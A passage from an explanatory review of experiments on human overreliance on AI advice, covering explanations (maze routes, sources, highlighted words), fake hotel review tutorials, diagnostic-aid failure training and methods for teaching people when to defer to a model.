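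The third experiment made mistakes on large mazes even more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted route stopped at the wall it would have crossed. For another 15, the route changed colour at that wall, and none of these 15 accepted a wrong suggestion. Because the group was so small, the true share of workers who would accept at least one could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

In the fifth experiment, 76 people chose between full pay for working with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay for also seeing an explanation. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions.

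These results give little direct evidence about whether people accepted the AI's right suggestions. However, in an exploratory analysis, highlighted routes also improved overall accuracy on large mazes. Greater suspicion alone probably didn't cause this, because anyone who rejected a right suggestion had to find the exit in a maze of 2,500 squares. More likely, the routes helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, since an unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right.

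The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker than it looks. The effect was statistically clear only on large mazes, but the intervals for the three sizes overlap so much that chance could account for the differences between them. Small mazes also left little overreliance to reduce. The comparisons with written directions used groups recruited at different times rather than randomly assigned groups.

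All participants in these four experiments had some practice with feedback, first alone and then with the AI, which made mistakes in practice too. Vasconcelos and colleagues added this phase because people in pilot tests had behaved erratically before they got used to the AI. During practice, those who saw highlighted routes could learn what a line through a wall meant. Because every group practiced, the experiments cannot show how much of the explanations' benefit depended on practice.

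### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, check it, or solve the problem alone, and tends to choose, perhaps unconsciously, whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

Suppose that a right answer is worth R, the AI is right with probability p, and someone who checks its answer ends up right with probability q. If checking costs c in time and effort, then accepting is worth pR and checking is worth qR − c. Checking therefore pays only if

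c < (q − p)R.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and checking raises accuracy to 95%, checking is worthwhile only if the person values the effort it takes at less than 15% of the reward. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a perfect check is worth no more than 1% of the reward. Rarely checking such a system may be sensible, even though the person will miss nearly all its mistakes.

Solving the problem alone is worth sR − k, where s is the person's own accuracy and k is the effort involved. In a small maze, k is so low that people can find the exit themselves without an explanation. In a large maze, k is high, so people effectively choose between accepting the AI's answer and checking it. A highlighted route makes checking easy, while written directions leave it about as laborious as solving the maze.

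A larger bonus could make checking worth the time. At the experiments' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earned 20 cents a minute. If checking raised accuracy from 80% to 95%, it would earn them an extra 7.5 cents per maze with the large bonus, enough to justify about 22 seconds of work. With the small bonus, it would justify less than half a second. But bonuses cannot fully explain the drop in overreliance, because highlighted routes also reduced it in the first experiment, which had no bonus.

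In a hospital or a court, R should also include the harm a wrong decision would do. Catching a rare mistake is then worth more effort to an overseer who bears some of that harm or cares about it. Paying staff by the number of cases they complete gives them a reason to check each case less carefully.

On this account, teaching people to read explanations could reduce overreliance by making checks quicker (a lower c) or more effective (a higher q). Telling people that AI makes mistakes wouldn't make checks easier, so it would help only if they had been overestimating the AI's accuracy.

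The account fits the two earlier experiments reasonably well. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review was too easy for explanations to save any effort, while the arguments for the logic questions were too hard to follow. They think simply accepting advice takes more time or effort when people have to wait for it or commit to an answer.

However, it is easy to explain a failure this way afterwards. Nobody had independently measured how much effort those checks took, so any null result can be put down to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. Before the mazes, the researchers had tested similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia passages, highlighting the AI's answer in a text of one or five paragraphs. They stopped early because there seemed to be no large effect, and concluded that even five paragraphs were easy to skim. That may be right, but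 the theory's clearest support still comes from a task chosen after a more realistic one failed to show a large effect.

### How mazes differ from real oversight

A maze is an unusually favourable test because the explanation is enough to verify the answer. Anyone can check whether the route shown crosses a wall, without knowing anything about mazes or machine learning. Each maze also has a single right answer, and every wrong answer has a visible fault.

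Few of the explanations that overseers see are like this. A heat map over a patient's bones suggests that something may be wrong with the model, but it does not show whether the patient has pneumonia. A list of risk factors can be accurate even when the payment is genuine. The legal assistant that quotes the case file comes closer, but it may have left out something important in the file.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their explanations were perfect by design, the stakes were low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. Small changes to the display, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, altered the results in pilot tests. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much easier than doing the task, and may need to invent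 new ones.

### Factual answers with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more realistic test. It asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them an AI's answer to each question. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a written explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
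|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative d′ values occur because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the AI's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. With sources, people discriminated better, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They accepted more wrong answers when given both sources and an explanation than when given sources alone.

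As the cost-benefit account would predict, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't, and their pay was the same however carefully they worked. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

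Some explanations contained a mistake almost as easy to see as a maze route that goes through a wall. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The average without an explanation was about 73%, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation. Only three of the 12 questions had such contradictions, and they arose by accident, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Still, easy verification came close to eliminating overreliance in the mazes but not here. People may have missed the contradiction or not done the arithmetic.

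People seem more likely to use evidence when it is easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict on the same screen with one click. They found this evidence more useful than anything else they saw, whether or not the AI was right. But they consulted it less often when they also had a written explanation, so an explanation can replace checking as well as assist it. They did turn to the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate.

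### Car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which explanations gave people little to verify. The 240 participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals. They judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable, using photographs, specifications and advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people override wrong advice. Participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

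Explanations produced a small, statistically significant gain in overall accuracy, but mainly by making people more likely to follow advice that was usually right. Discrimination hardly changed (d′ was about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them). Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, well below the deference baseline of 75%. According to the study, its explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. On the cost-benefit account, they therefore left the price about as hard to check as before.

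Another result is harder to explain that way. Some participants saw the overall advice along with two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, these participants overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw just the overall advice. Agreement looked like a quick, effortless check, but it gave no information about whether the advice was right, because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions.

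Making checks easier is therefore not enough if people cannot tell a real check from something that only looks like one. A lesson could warn them that two verdicts from one model may share the same mistake, though this experiment did not test such a lesson. Knowledge of the task may also help, since participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override the AI when it was wrong. The study does not report whether they also rejected more of its good advice.

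## Tutorials that teach lay readers to spot fake hotel reviews

A line through a wall proves that an AI's solution to a maze is wrong, but no single word in a hotel review proves that its writer never stayed there. Highlighted words therefore help only readers who know what they indicate. Researchers at the University of Colorado tested whether a short tutorial could teach this to lay people. The tutorial improved their judgment of reviews, but there is much less evidence that it taught them to catch the model's mistakes.

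The reviews come from a collection that Myle Ott and colleagues built for research on deception. It contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake reviews by online workers who imagined their stay. Readers must decide from the text alone whether a review is genuine. Half are fake, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and untrained people do little better.

A simple program, a linear support vector machine (SVM), does far better. It gives each word a fixed weight towards "genuine" or "deceptive" and adds up the weights. After training on 80% of the reviews, it classified about 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

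### Explanations without a tutorial

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, first tried showing people explanations while they judged hotel reviews. Each version had 80 online workers, who practised on three reviews with the answers revealed and then judged 20 more.

| Shown with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
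| Model's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Other participants saw shaded words but no prediction, and did only slightly better than those who saw neither. The shading marked the ten words with the largest weights. All ten were the same colour, because showing which answer each word favoured would have revealed the prediction.

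When people saw the prediction, shading made them follow it more. They agreed with the model 78.7% of the time with real shading and 73.4% with shading on random words, both higher than with the prediction alone. People followed the model more even when they were falsely told it was only 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the statement also explained that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

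Given an accuracy of 72.5% and an agreement rate of 78.7%, people with real shading must have accepted about 79% of the model's right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. They therefore barely distinguished the two (d′ of about 0.2), and Lai and Tan report that the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit of shading probably came from people following the model more often, since it was usually right.

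One participant noticed many uses of "my" in a fake review, one of three practice reviews, and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suspected that highlights shown without a prediction might not have helped at all if participants hadn't seen the practice reviews. They proposed teaching people what the highlights mean before asking people to use them.

### Rules and worked examples

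Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, built two forms of tutorial for spotting fake hotel reviews. One was a page of six rules paraphrased from scientific papers on fake reviews. Fake reviews tend to dwell on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and to use more superlatives, verbs and emotional words. Genuine ones are more concrete, especially about space, with words like "small", "bathroom" and "location".

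The other form was a set of ten worked examples. The participant judged a review, then saw the right answer, the SVM's prediction and its ten most important words, in red if they suggested a fake and green if they suggested a genuine review. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the examples:

- random selection
- SP-LIME, a method that picks examples to cover as many of the model's important words as possible
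- spaced repetition, which favours important words that reappear at least three examples later, because people remember material better when they meet it again after a gap

A fifth tutorial showed the rules before and after the spaced-repetition examples.

In the first experiment, 480 online workers received one of the five tutorials or none, then judged 20 reviews without help. Trained participants were right about 60% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the SVM. The reported effect size implies that training added roughly five or six percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 20. All five trained groups did better than the untrained one, but the difference was statistically significant only for the rules and the random examples.

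The researchers had expected carefully chosen examples to beat random ones, and the combination of rules and examples to do best. Neither prediction held, and no tutorial clearly beat another. Participants' opinions poorly predicted which tutorials helped. About 90% of those who received the combination called it useful, a significantly higher share than for random examples, yet random examples were one of the two tutorials with a clear benefit.

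The study provides better evidence than most training studies because it included an untrained group, but it does not show that people learned from the model's explanations. The worked examples also gave people practice with the right answers, and no group saw the same reviews and answers without highlights. People who received only the rules improved without seeing any highlighted reviews.

### Why "Chicago" suggests a fake

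One of the SVM's strongest signs of a fake review was the word "Chicago", even though every hotel in the collection is in Chicago and real guests also have reason to mention the city. The researchers' explanation is that people inventing a stay have no particular places to describe, so they name the city instead. A real guest can mention the slow elevator or the walk to a nearby park.

The highlights show which words are associated with deceptive reviews, but not why. In one tutorial example, the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will".

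Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues had 16 engineering graduate students think aloud while they took a tutorial and judged reviews. All 12 who saw worked examples were confused about why particular words counted as evidence, and seven relied on memorising or matching words. One reasoned, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", and could find no "rhyme or reason" behind the words. Some made up reasons to help them remember. All eight who saw a list of rules remembered and applied a couple of them, though those who saw only the rules found the list too long to memorise.

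Knowing why a word suggests a fake review matters most when the model is used on unfamiliar cases. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific comparison by a well-travelled guest. The model would wrongly treat the word as a sign of a fake, and so would a reader who had only memorised it. Knowing why people name the hotel's city in invented reviews would lead a reader to discount "Chicago" there and perhaps become suspicious of "New York" instead. The experiments used only Chicago hotels, so they did not test whether anyone could do this.

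### Highlights after training

All 480 participants in the second experiment received the combined tutorial, then different kinds of help while judging reviews. Highlights in a single colour made no significant difference to accuracy. Red and green highlights raised it from about 60% to about 70%, and it exceeded 70% in the versions with the most help. Adding the model's prediction, the rules and a statement of the model's accuracy brought no significant gain over red and green highlights alone.

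However, the coloured highlights nearly reveal the model's prediction. The SVM adds up word weights, so a reader who sees mostly red can usually infer that the model classified the review as fake. Accuracy may therefore rise only because people follow the colours. The tutorial also did not clearly improve on explanations alone, since untrained people in the 2019 study reached 72.5% accuracy when shown the prediction and shaded words. This comparison is rough because the two studies recruited people separately.

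The third experiment combined training with live highlights. Another 480 people judged reviews with highlights but no stated prediction. Half of them first worked through the spaced-repetition examples, and the other half received no training. The highlights were based on the SVM or on BERT, a neural-network language model that classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. The BERT highlights came from either LIME or the model's attention values, which indicate how heavily it weights each word internally.

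Training improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlight. The SVM's highlights led to the highest accuracy, about 70% after training, followed by BERT with LIME and then BERT's attention values. BERT was the more accurate model, but the SVM's highlights were probably easier to learn from because the SVM gives "Chicago" the same weight in every review, so a lesson from one example carries over to the next. BERT processes words in context, and Lai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that explanations of such models vary more. The attention values had the further disadvantage of not showing which answer a word favoured.

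This is the strongest evidence that a tutorial helps people use explanations, but it does not show whether they used them more critically. A person who learns that red words are a good sign of a fake will follow the model more closely, which raises accuracy with this model.

### A repeat with argument-based explanations

In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) repeated the exercise with 100 online workers and a different kind of explanation. Their model uses patterns of words instead of single words, and the patterns can conflict. In "nothing better than hot sausages", "better" suggests praise, but the pattern "nothing" followed by a positive word suggests a complaint. A flat list would show "better" as the main reason for a favourable verdict, even though the other pattern cancels most of its effect. The new method treats patterns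 as arguments that support or attack one another and adjusts their scores to reflect this. A "shallow" version showed only the main arguments, and a "deep" version let people open the arguments beneath them.

Participants judged ten reviews, worked through ten tutorial examples, and then judged the original ten reviews twice more, first without help and then with highlights but no prediction. Each type of explanation had 25 participants. The table gives average scores out of ten.

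| Explanation | Before tutorial | After tutorial | After tutorial, with highlights | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM words | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Flat list of patterns | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Arguments, shallow | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Arguments, deep | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The tutorial alone produced no significant improvement. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a gain of the size found in 2020, but the average score across all 100 people did not rise either (5.49 before and 5.46 after). The design may have hidden some learning, because participants saw their earlier answers beside the repeated reviews and may have been reluctant to change them.

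Scores rose significantly once highlights appeared, but the type of explanation made no significant difference. The study also had no untrained group, so the tutorial may not have contributed to the gain. One participant who scored eight with the SVM's highlights described how to spot a fake: "If it has more red than green". This rule just reads off the model's prediction, so a reader who follows it can't tell when the prediction is wrong.

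### Learning the task or learning to oversee

People might have learned from the model how fake reviews differ from genuine ones, or they might have learned when the model is likely to be wrong. Either would raise their accuracy, but only the second is specific to oversight. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish between understanding the task, the model's behaviour and the model's errors. They argue that explanations derived only from a model can show how it behaves, but cannot reveal where it errs unless people bring their own relevant knowledge. For example, "Chicago" in red shows that the SVM responds to that word, but people need some idea of how real guests write to judge whether it is a good reason in this review.

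The tutorials never showed participants the model making a mistake, because all ten worked examples happened to be reviews it had classified correctly. Lai and colleagues concede that their tutorials failed to establish proper trust in the model's predictions, and they recommend teaching its weaknesses as well as its strengths. A later experiment on the same kind of reviews, *To Err Is AI!* (2024), used a debugging exercise for that purpose.

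The data on trust do not show whether training helped. In the second experiment, trained participants agreed with the model significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but everyone in that experiment had received the tutorial, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained people in the 2019 study also agreed more often with correct predictions in all five versions that showed a prediction, though the difference was significant in only two.

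Such a gap can also arise when readers don't judge the model at all. Suppose a reader ignores the model and classifies 60% of reviews correctly, whether or not the model gets them right. With only two possible answers, this reader will agree with 60% of the model's right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. Some skill at the task is therefore enough to produce the pattern in the trust data. The first experiment shows directly that people learned something about the task, but no comparable evidence shows that they learned about the model's errors.

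Task knowledge can still help an overseer, but knowledge learned from the model tends to reproduce the model's errors. If a genuine guest writes about "my husband" and "Chicago", the SVM may classify the review as fake, and a reader who learned those signs from the SVM will probably agree. A reader who applied the SVM's word weights perfectly would match its accuracy of 86.3% and catch none of its errors.

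Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested more directly whether people can learn how a model behaves. In 90-minute sessions, 173 online workers guessed how a model would classify hotel reviews from the same collection, then edited each review to try to change the model's classification. Some workers saw highlights during practice, but none saw them in the test rounds. Highlights did not significantly improve their guesses. For a simple linear model, workers guessed correctly 54.5% of the time with highlights and 53.1% without. For BERT, the figures were 56.4% with LIME highlights and 57.1% without.

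A list of key words worked better for editing. The researchers trained a simple model to imitate BERT and gave one group highlights from it, along with its 20 strongest words for each verdict. In the test rounds, this group's edits changed BERT's verdict on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. But the group was no better at guessing BERT's verdict. They had apparently learned some of the words that affect the verdict without learning how BERT weighs them together. Predicting BERT's mistakes would be harder still, since that requires knowing both its answer and the right one.

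### Trained readers against the deference baseline

Trained people reached about 60% accuracy on their own and somewhat over 70% with the most help, well below the 86.3% they would have reached by accepting every prediction from the SVM. In the second experiment, 26 of the 320 people who had coloured highlights (8.1%) beat the SVM on the 20 reviews they judged. Luck could explain much of this result, which Lai and colleagues take as a hopeful sign. Someone with a true accuracy of 72% would beat the SVM on 20 reviews roughly 4% to 9% of the time, depending on how much their mistakes overlap with the SVM's.

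Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the 2019 data and found that always following the model beat people's actual performance in every version they examined. They calculated that an ideal decision-maker, choosing for each review between the model's answer and a person's unaided one, would have done only slightly better than copying the model. Untrained people knew too little about fake reviews to contribute much, which makes this a poor task for showing that a person and an AI together can outperform the AI alone.

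Task training might be more useful if people judged the reviews before seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI decide independently, with a second person settling any disagreement. This usually worked better than giving one person the AI's advice with an explanation. It did worse in three comparisons, all on these hotel reviews, because people without AI help were barely better than chance at judging them.

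If two people with 51% accuracy and a model with 87% accuracy made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 70% of the time. Training both people to 60% would raise that to 78%. For the vote to beat the model alone, each person would need about 72% accuracy without help, and more if they had learned the task from the model and shared its mistakes.

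## Training people on the model's mistakes

The hotel-review tutorials showed people only cases the model had got right. An obvious remedy is to show them its mistakes as well. Researchers studying industrial automation were already trying this in the 2000s with operators who relied on a machine to diagnose faults.

### Operators who had seen the aid fail

Engineering students at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a reading such as oxygen or pressure left its normal range, an automated aid usually raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they also had two other tasks.

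Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared two ways of preparing 24 students for a diagnostic aid's failures. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. The other half trained with an aid that worked every time.

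In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before a reading became extreme, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The students who had seen it fail also looked at the gauges more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute instead of 14.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). By then, the students who had started with only a warning had also seen the aid fail, and they seem to have learned as much from that as the others had from the training. These percentages come from only about ten people per group, though.

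Experiencing missed alarms in training did not make students more likely to check the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, wrong diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function that people rely on.

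*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined how long the effect of a single wrong diagnosis lasts. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
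| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, the early failure reduced overreliance from 20% to 5%, a statistically significant difference. In the longer session, students who had seen it kept checking almost all the relevant readings (97%, against 92% for the others), even after their trust in the aid had begun to recover. But after 20 correct diagnoses, the number of students who made errors differed by only one between the two groups, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts.

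More checking also did not guarantee that students took in what they saw. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that could have shown it was wrong, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen.

Neither experiment's published results include how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so they do not show whether students got better at recognising wrong diagnoses or just became more suspicious of all of them. The conditions did favour better recognition, because the students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and could check a suspect diagnosis against the gauges. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this field, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is compatible with these results if "prevented" means eliminated, since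 some students still followed wrong diagnoses after seeing the aid fail.

### Correcting highlighted words

*To Err Is AI!* describes an attempt to teach people about the failures of both a model and its explanations. In the study, 234 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with a BERT model's verdict and highlighted words. They judged one batch of ten reviews before an exercise and another after it. The model was right on eight reviews in each batch.

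In the exercise, 177 of the workers reviewed eight more reviews. They changed the colour of any word they thought the model had marked wrongly and said whether its verdict was right. They then learned the correct answer and which highlights they should have changed. The researchers had chosen those highlights using the written guidelines for spotting fakes. For instance, the model had marked "Hotel" and "Monaco" as signs of a fake in one review, but the researchers considered them neutral. The other 57 workers judged the same eight reviews without making corrections or receiving feedback.

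The published accuracy and agreement figures are enough to work out how often people accepted right and wrong verdicts. If a is the share of right verdicts accepted and b the share of wrong ones, then

agreement = 0.8a + 0.2b

accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b).

The table gives the results for everyone who did the exercise and, separately, for the 58 people who saw the model's wrong verdicts first.

| | Everyone, before | Everyone, after | Failures first, before | Failures first, after |
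|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Agreement with the model | 68% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 72% | 68% | 74% | 68% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 53% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| c | −0.32 | −0.33 | −0.42 | −0.33 |

Across everyone who did the exercise, the acceptance threshold hardly moved, and the ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones appears to have got worse. People who saw the failures first became less likely to accept correct verdicts but accepted just as many wrong ones as before. The figures for wrong verdicts are rough, because each person saw only two per batch and rounding alone could shift them by two or three points.

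The pattern was similar when a person's first answer differed from the model's. After the exercise, people switched to the model's answer less often when it was right (30% of the time, down from 38%) and slightly more often when it was wrong (39%, up from 36%). In the group that saw failures first, the rate of switching to right answers fell from 43% to 29%.

The exercise may not have caused these changes. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the other changes were not, and no group that did the exercise changed significantly more or less than the comparison group. The safest conclusion is that the 177 people who practised finding a model's mistakes showed no sign of getting better at it.

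### Why seeing the failures first might matter

The researchers expected the order of the eight reviews to matter because people tend to form a view of a machine early and let it shape how they interpret later evidence. The results were in the expected direction, but the differences between the orders were not statistically significant. People who started with the model's failures lowered their estimate of its accuracy from 6.0 correct verdicts in ten to 5.6, while those who started with its successes raised theirs from 5.9 to 6.1.

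An early failure had helped in the spacecraft experiments. One likely reason for the different result is that those students had been overlooking an aid's mistakes, whereas the hotel-review workers already underrated the model. They thought it was right about 60% of the time, when it was right 80% of the time, and they believed they were more accurate than it was. An exercise in which half of the verdicts were wrong was unlikely to correct that impression. Anyone who had accepted every verdict in the second batch would have scored 80%, well above the 63% that people achieved after the exercise.

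The exercise also did little to help people decide which verdicts to doubt. The researchers chose four reviews in which the highlights and guidelines together made the right answer easy to find and four in which they did not. The model was right on half of each group. People could learn that both verdicts and highlights sometimes fail, but not which kinds of reviews the model tends to misjudge. The spacecraft students could respond to a similar lesson by checking the gauges, but people judging hotel reviews had nothing similar to check.

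### Showing people their own errors

People may also reject good advice because they think too highly of their own judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial designed to correct this. 249 online workers answered two batches of six logic questions. They answered each question first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each batch. Between the batches, about half took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why any wrong answers they had chosen were wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the tutorial questions. The other workers answered the same four questions without feedback.

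The researchers sorted people by whether they had overestimated or underestimated their score on the first batch. The table shows how these groups did before and after the tutorial.

| | Underraters, before | Underraters, after | Overraters, before | Overraters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 70% | 60% | 57% |
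| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

The tutorial seems to have helped workers who had overrated their own ability and harmed those who had underrated it. He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought, saw the AI make mistakes, and then relied on themselves too much. However, this group agreed with the AI about as often after the tutorial as before, and workers' stated trust in the AI did not change either.

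A simpler explanation is luck. On a batch of six questions, chance typically moves a person's score by about 20 percentage points in either direction. People who score unusually well by luck are likely to have underestimated their score, and people who score unusually badly are likely to have overestimated it. On the next batch, both groups should move back towards the average even if nobody has taught them anything. Here they moved to 55% and 51%, and the average for all participants over both batches was 57%.

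A comparison with overraters and underraters who didn't take the tutorial could have tested this explanation, but the researchers report analyzing the two groups only among people who took it. Across all participants, they found that the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch. They also report that the tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate, reducing the average error from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But that analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so some improvement was likely even without the tutorial.

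### Finding where a model fails

Onboarding can instead tell people which of a model's outputs to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that such information should be actionable, simple and significant. Actionable information helps people decide whether to rely on the AI and how to correct it if it is wrong. Simple information is short enough to remember, and significant information covers only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. "This model underrates self-employed applicants, so look at their accounts" is actionable and simple, and it is significant if there are enough such applicants or the mistakes are serious.

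Someone has to find these weaknesses before anyone can teach them. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed two methods for doing so, which share most of their steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers that the model did not see during training.
2. For each case, compare the AI's answer with what people would have answered alone, and mark whether it is better to use the AI or ignore it.
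3. Convert each case into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar cases end up close together.
4. Search for a group of neighbouring cases, or region, in which the same choice is usually best and in which following that choice would prevent the most mistakes.
5. Add that region to the lesson and repeat the search, counting only mistakes that the earlier regions would not already prevent.

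Suppose that the lender from earlier in this report has records of 100 self-employed applicants. The model was right about 60 of them, and staff working alone would have been right about 75. If staff currently accept every one of the model's recommendations, they make 40 mistakes. Telling them to ignore the model for these applicants would reduce that to 25, a gain of 15. In general, the gain from a region is

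gain = Σ (loss from people's current choices − loss from following the rule),

added up over all the cases in it. The loss can simply be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. The gain depends on what people already do. If staff already ignored the model for self-employed applicants, teaching them to do so would gain nothing, however bad the model was.

### Teaching with examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) used one typical case to teach each region. The method assumes that people facing a new case recall similar ones and repeat what worked, and otherwise fall back on their old habits. If people learned exactly this way and never applied a lesson to cases it didn't fit, choosing the examples one at a time would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size.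 In an image-classification task, four examples raised simulated learners' accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, compared with 97.9% for perfect choices about when to use the AI.

Real people found it harder. The researchers asked 150 online workers questions about Wikipedia passages, with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. A third of the workers studied nine examples, each from a different topic. They answered each question, then saw the right answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw one case where it was best to use the AI and one where it was not, along with ten words typical of the region. They then wrote a rule in their own words, which stayed on the screen during the test.

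A second group studied 18 examples chosen with LIME, without the contrasting cases or the description of the region. The third group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer to each test question. The two trained groups saw only the question when deciding whether to let the AI answer. The acceptance rates below are derived from the reported scores and how often people let the AI answer. The overall score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

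| Group | Overall score | Let the AI answer when it was right | Let the AI answer when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 61% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Examples chosen with LIME | 52.9 | 47% | 44% | 0.07 |
| Examples of regions | 58.2 | 60% | 51% | 0.23 |
| – those who wrote accurate rules | 62.8 | 61% | 47% | 0.37 |
| – those who did not | 53.5 | 63% | 55% | 0.20 |

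People taught by regions did no better overall than people who had no teaching. But the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, so the lesson may still have helped. Trained people did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6), which suggests that they learned something about when not to leave a question to the AI.

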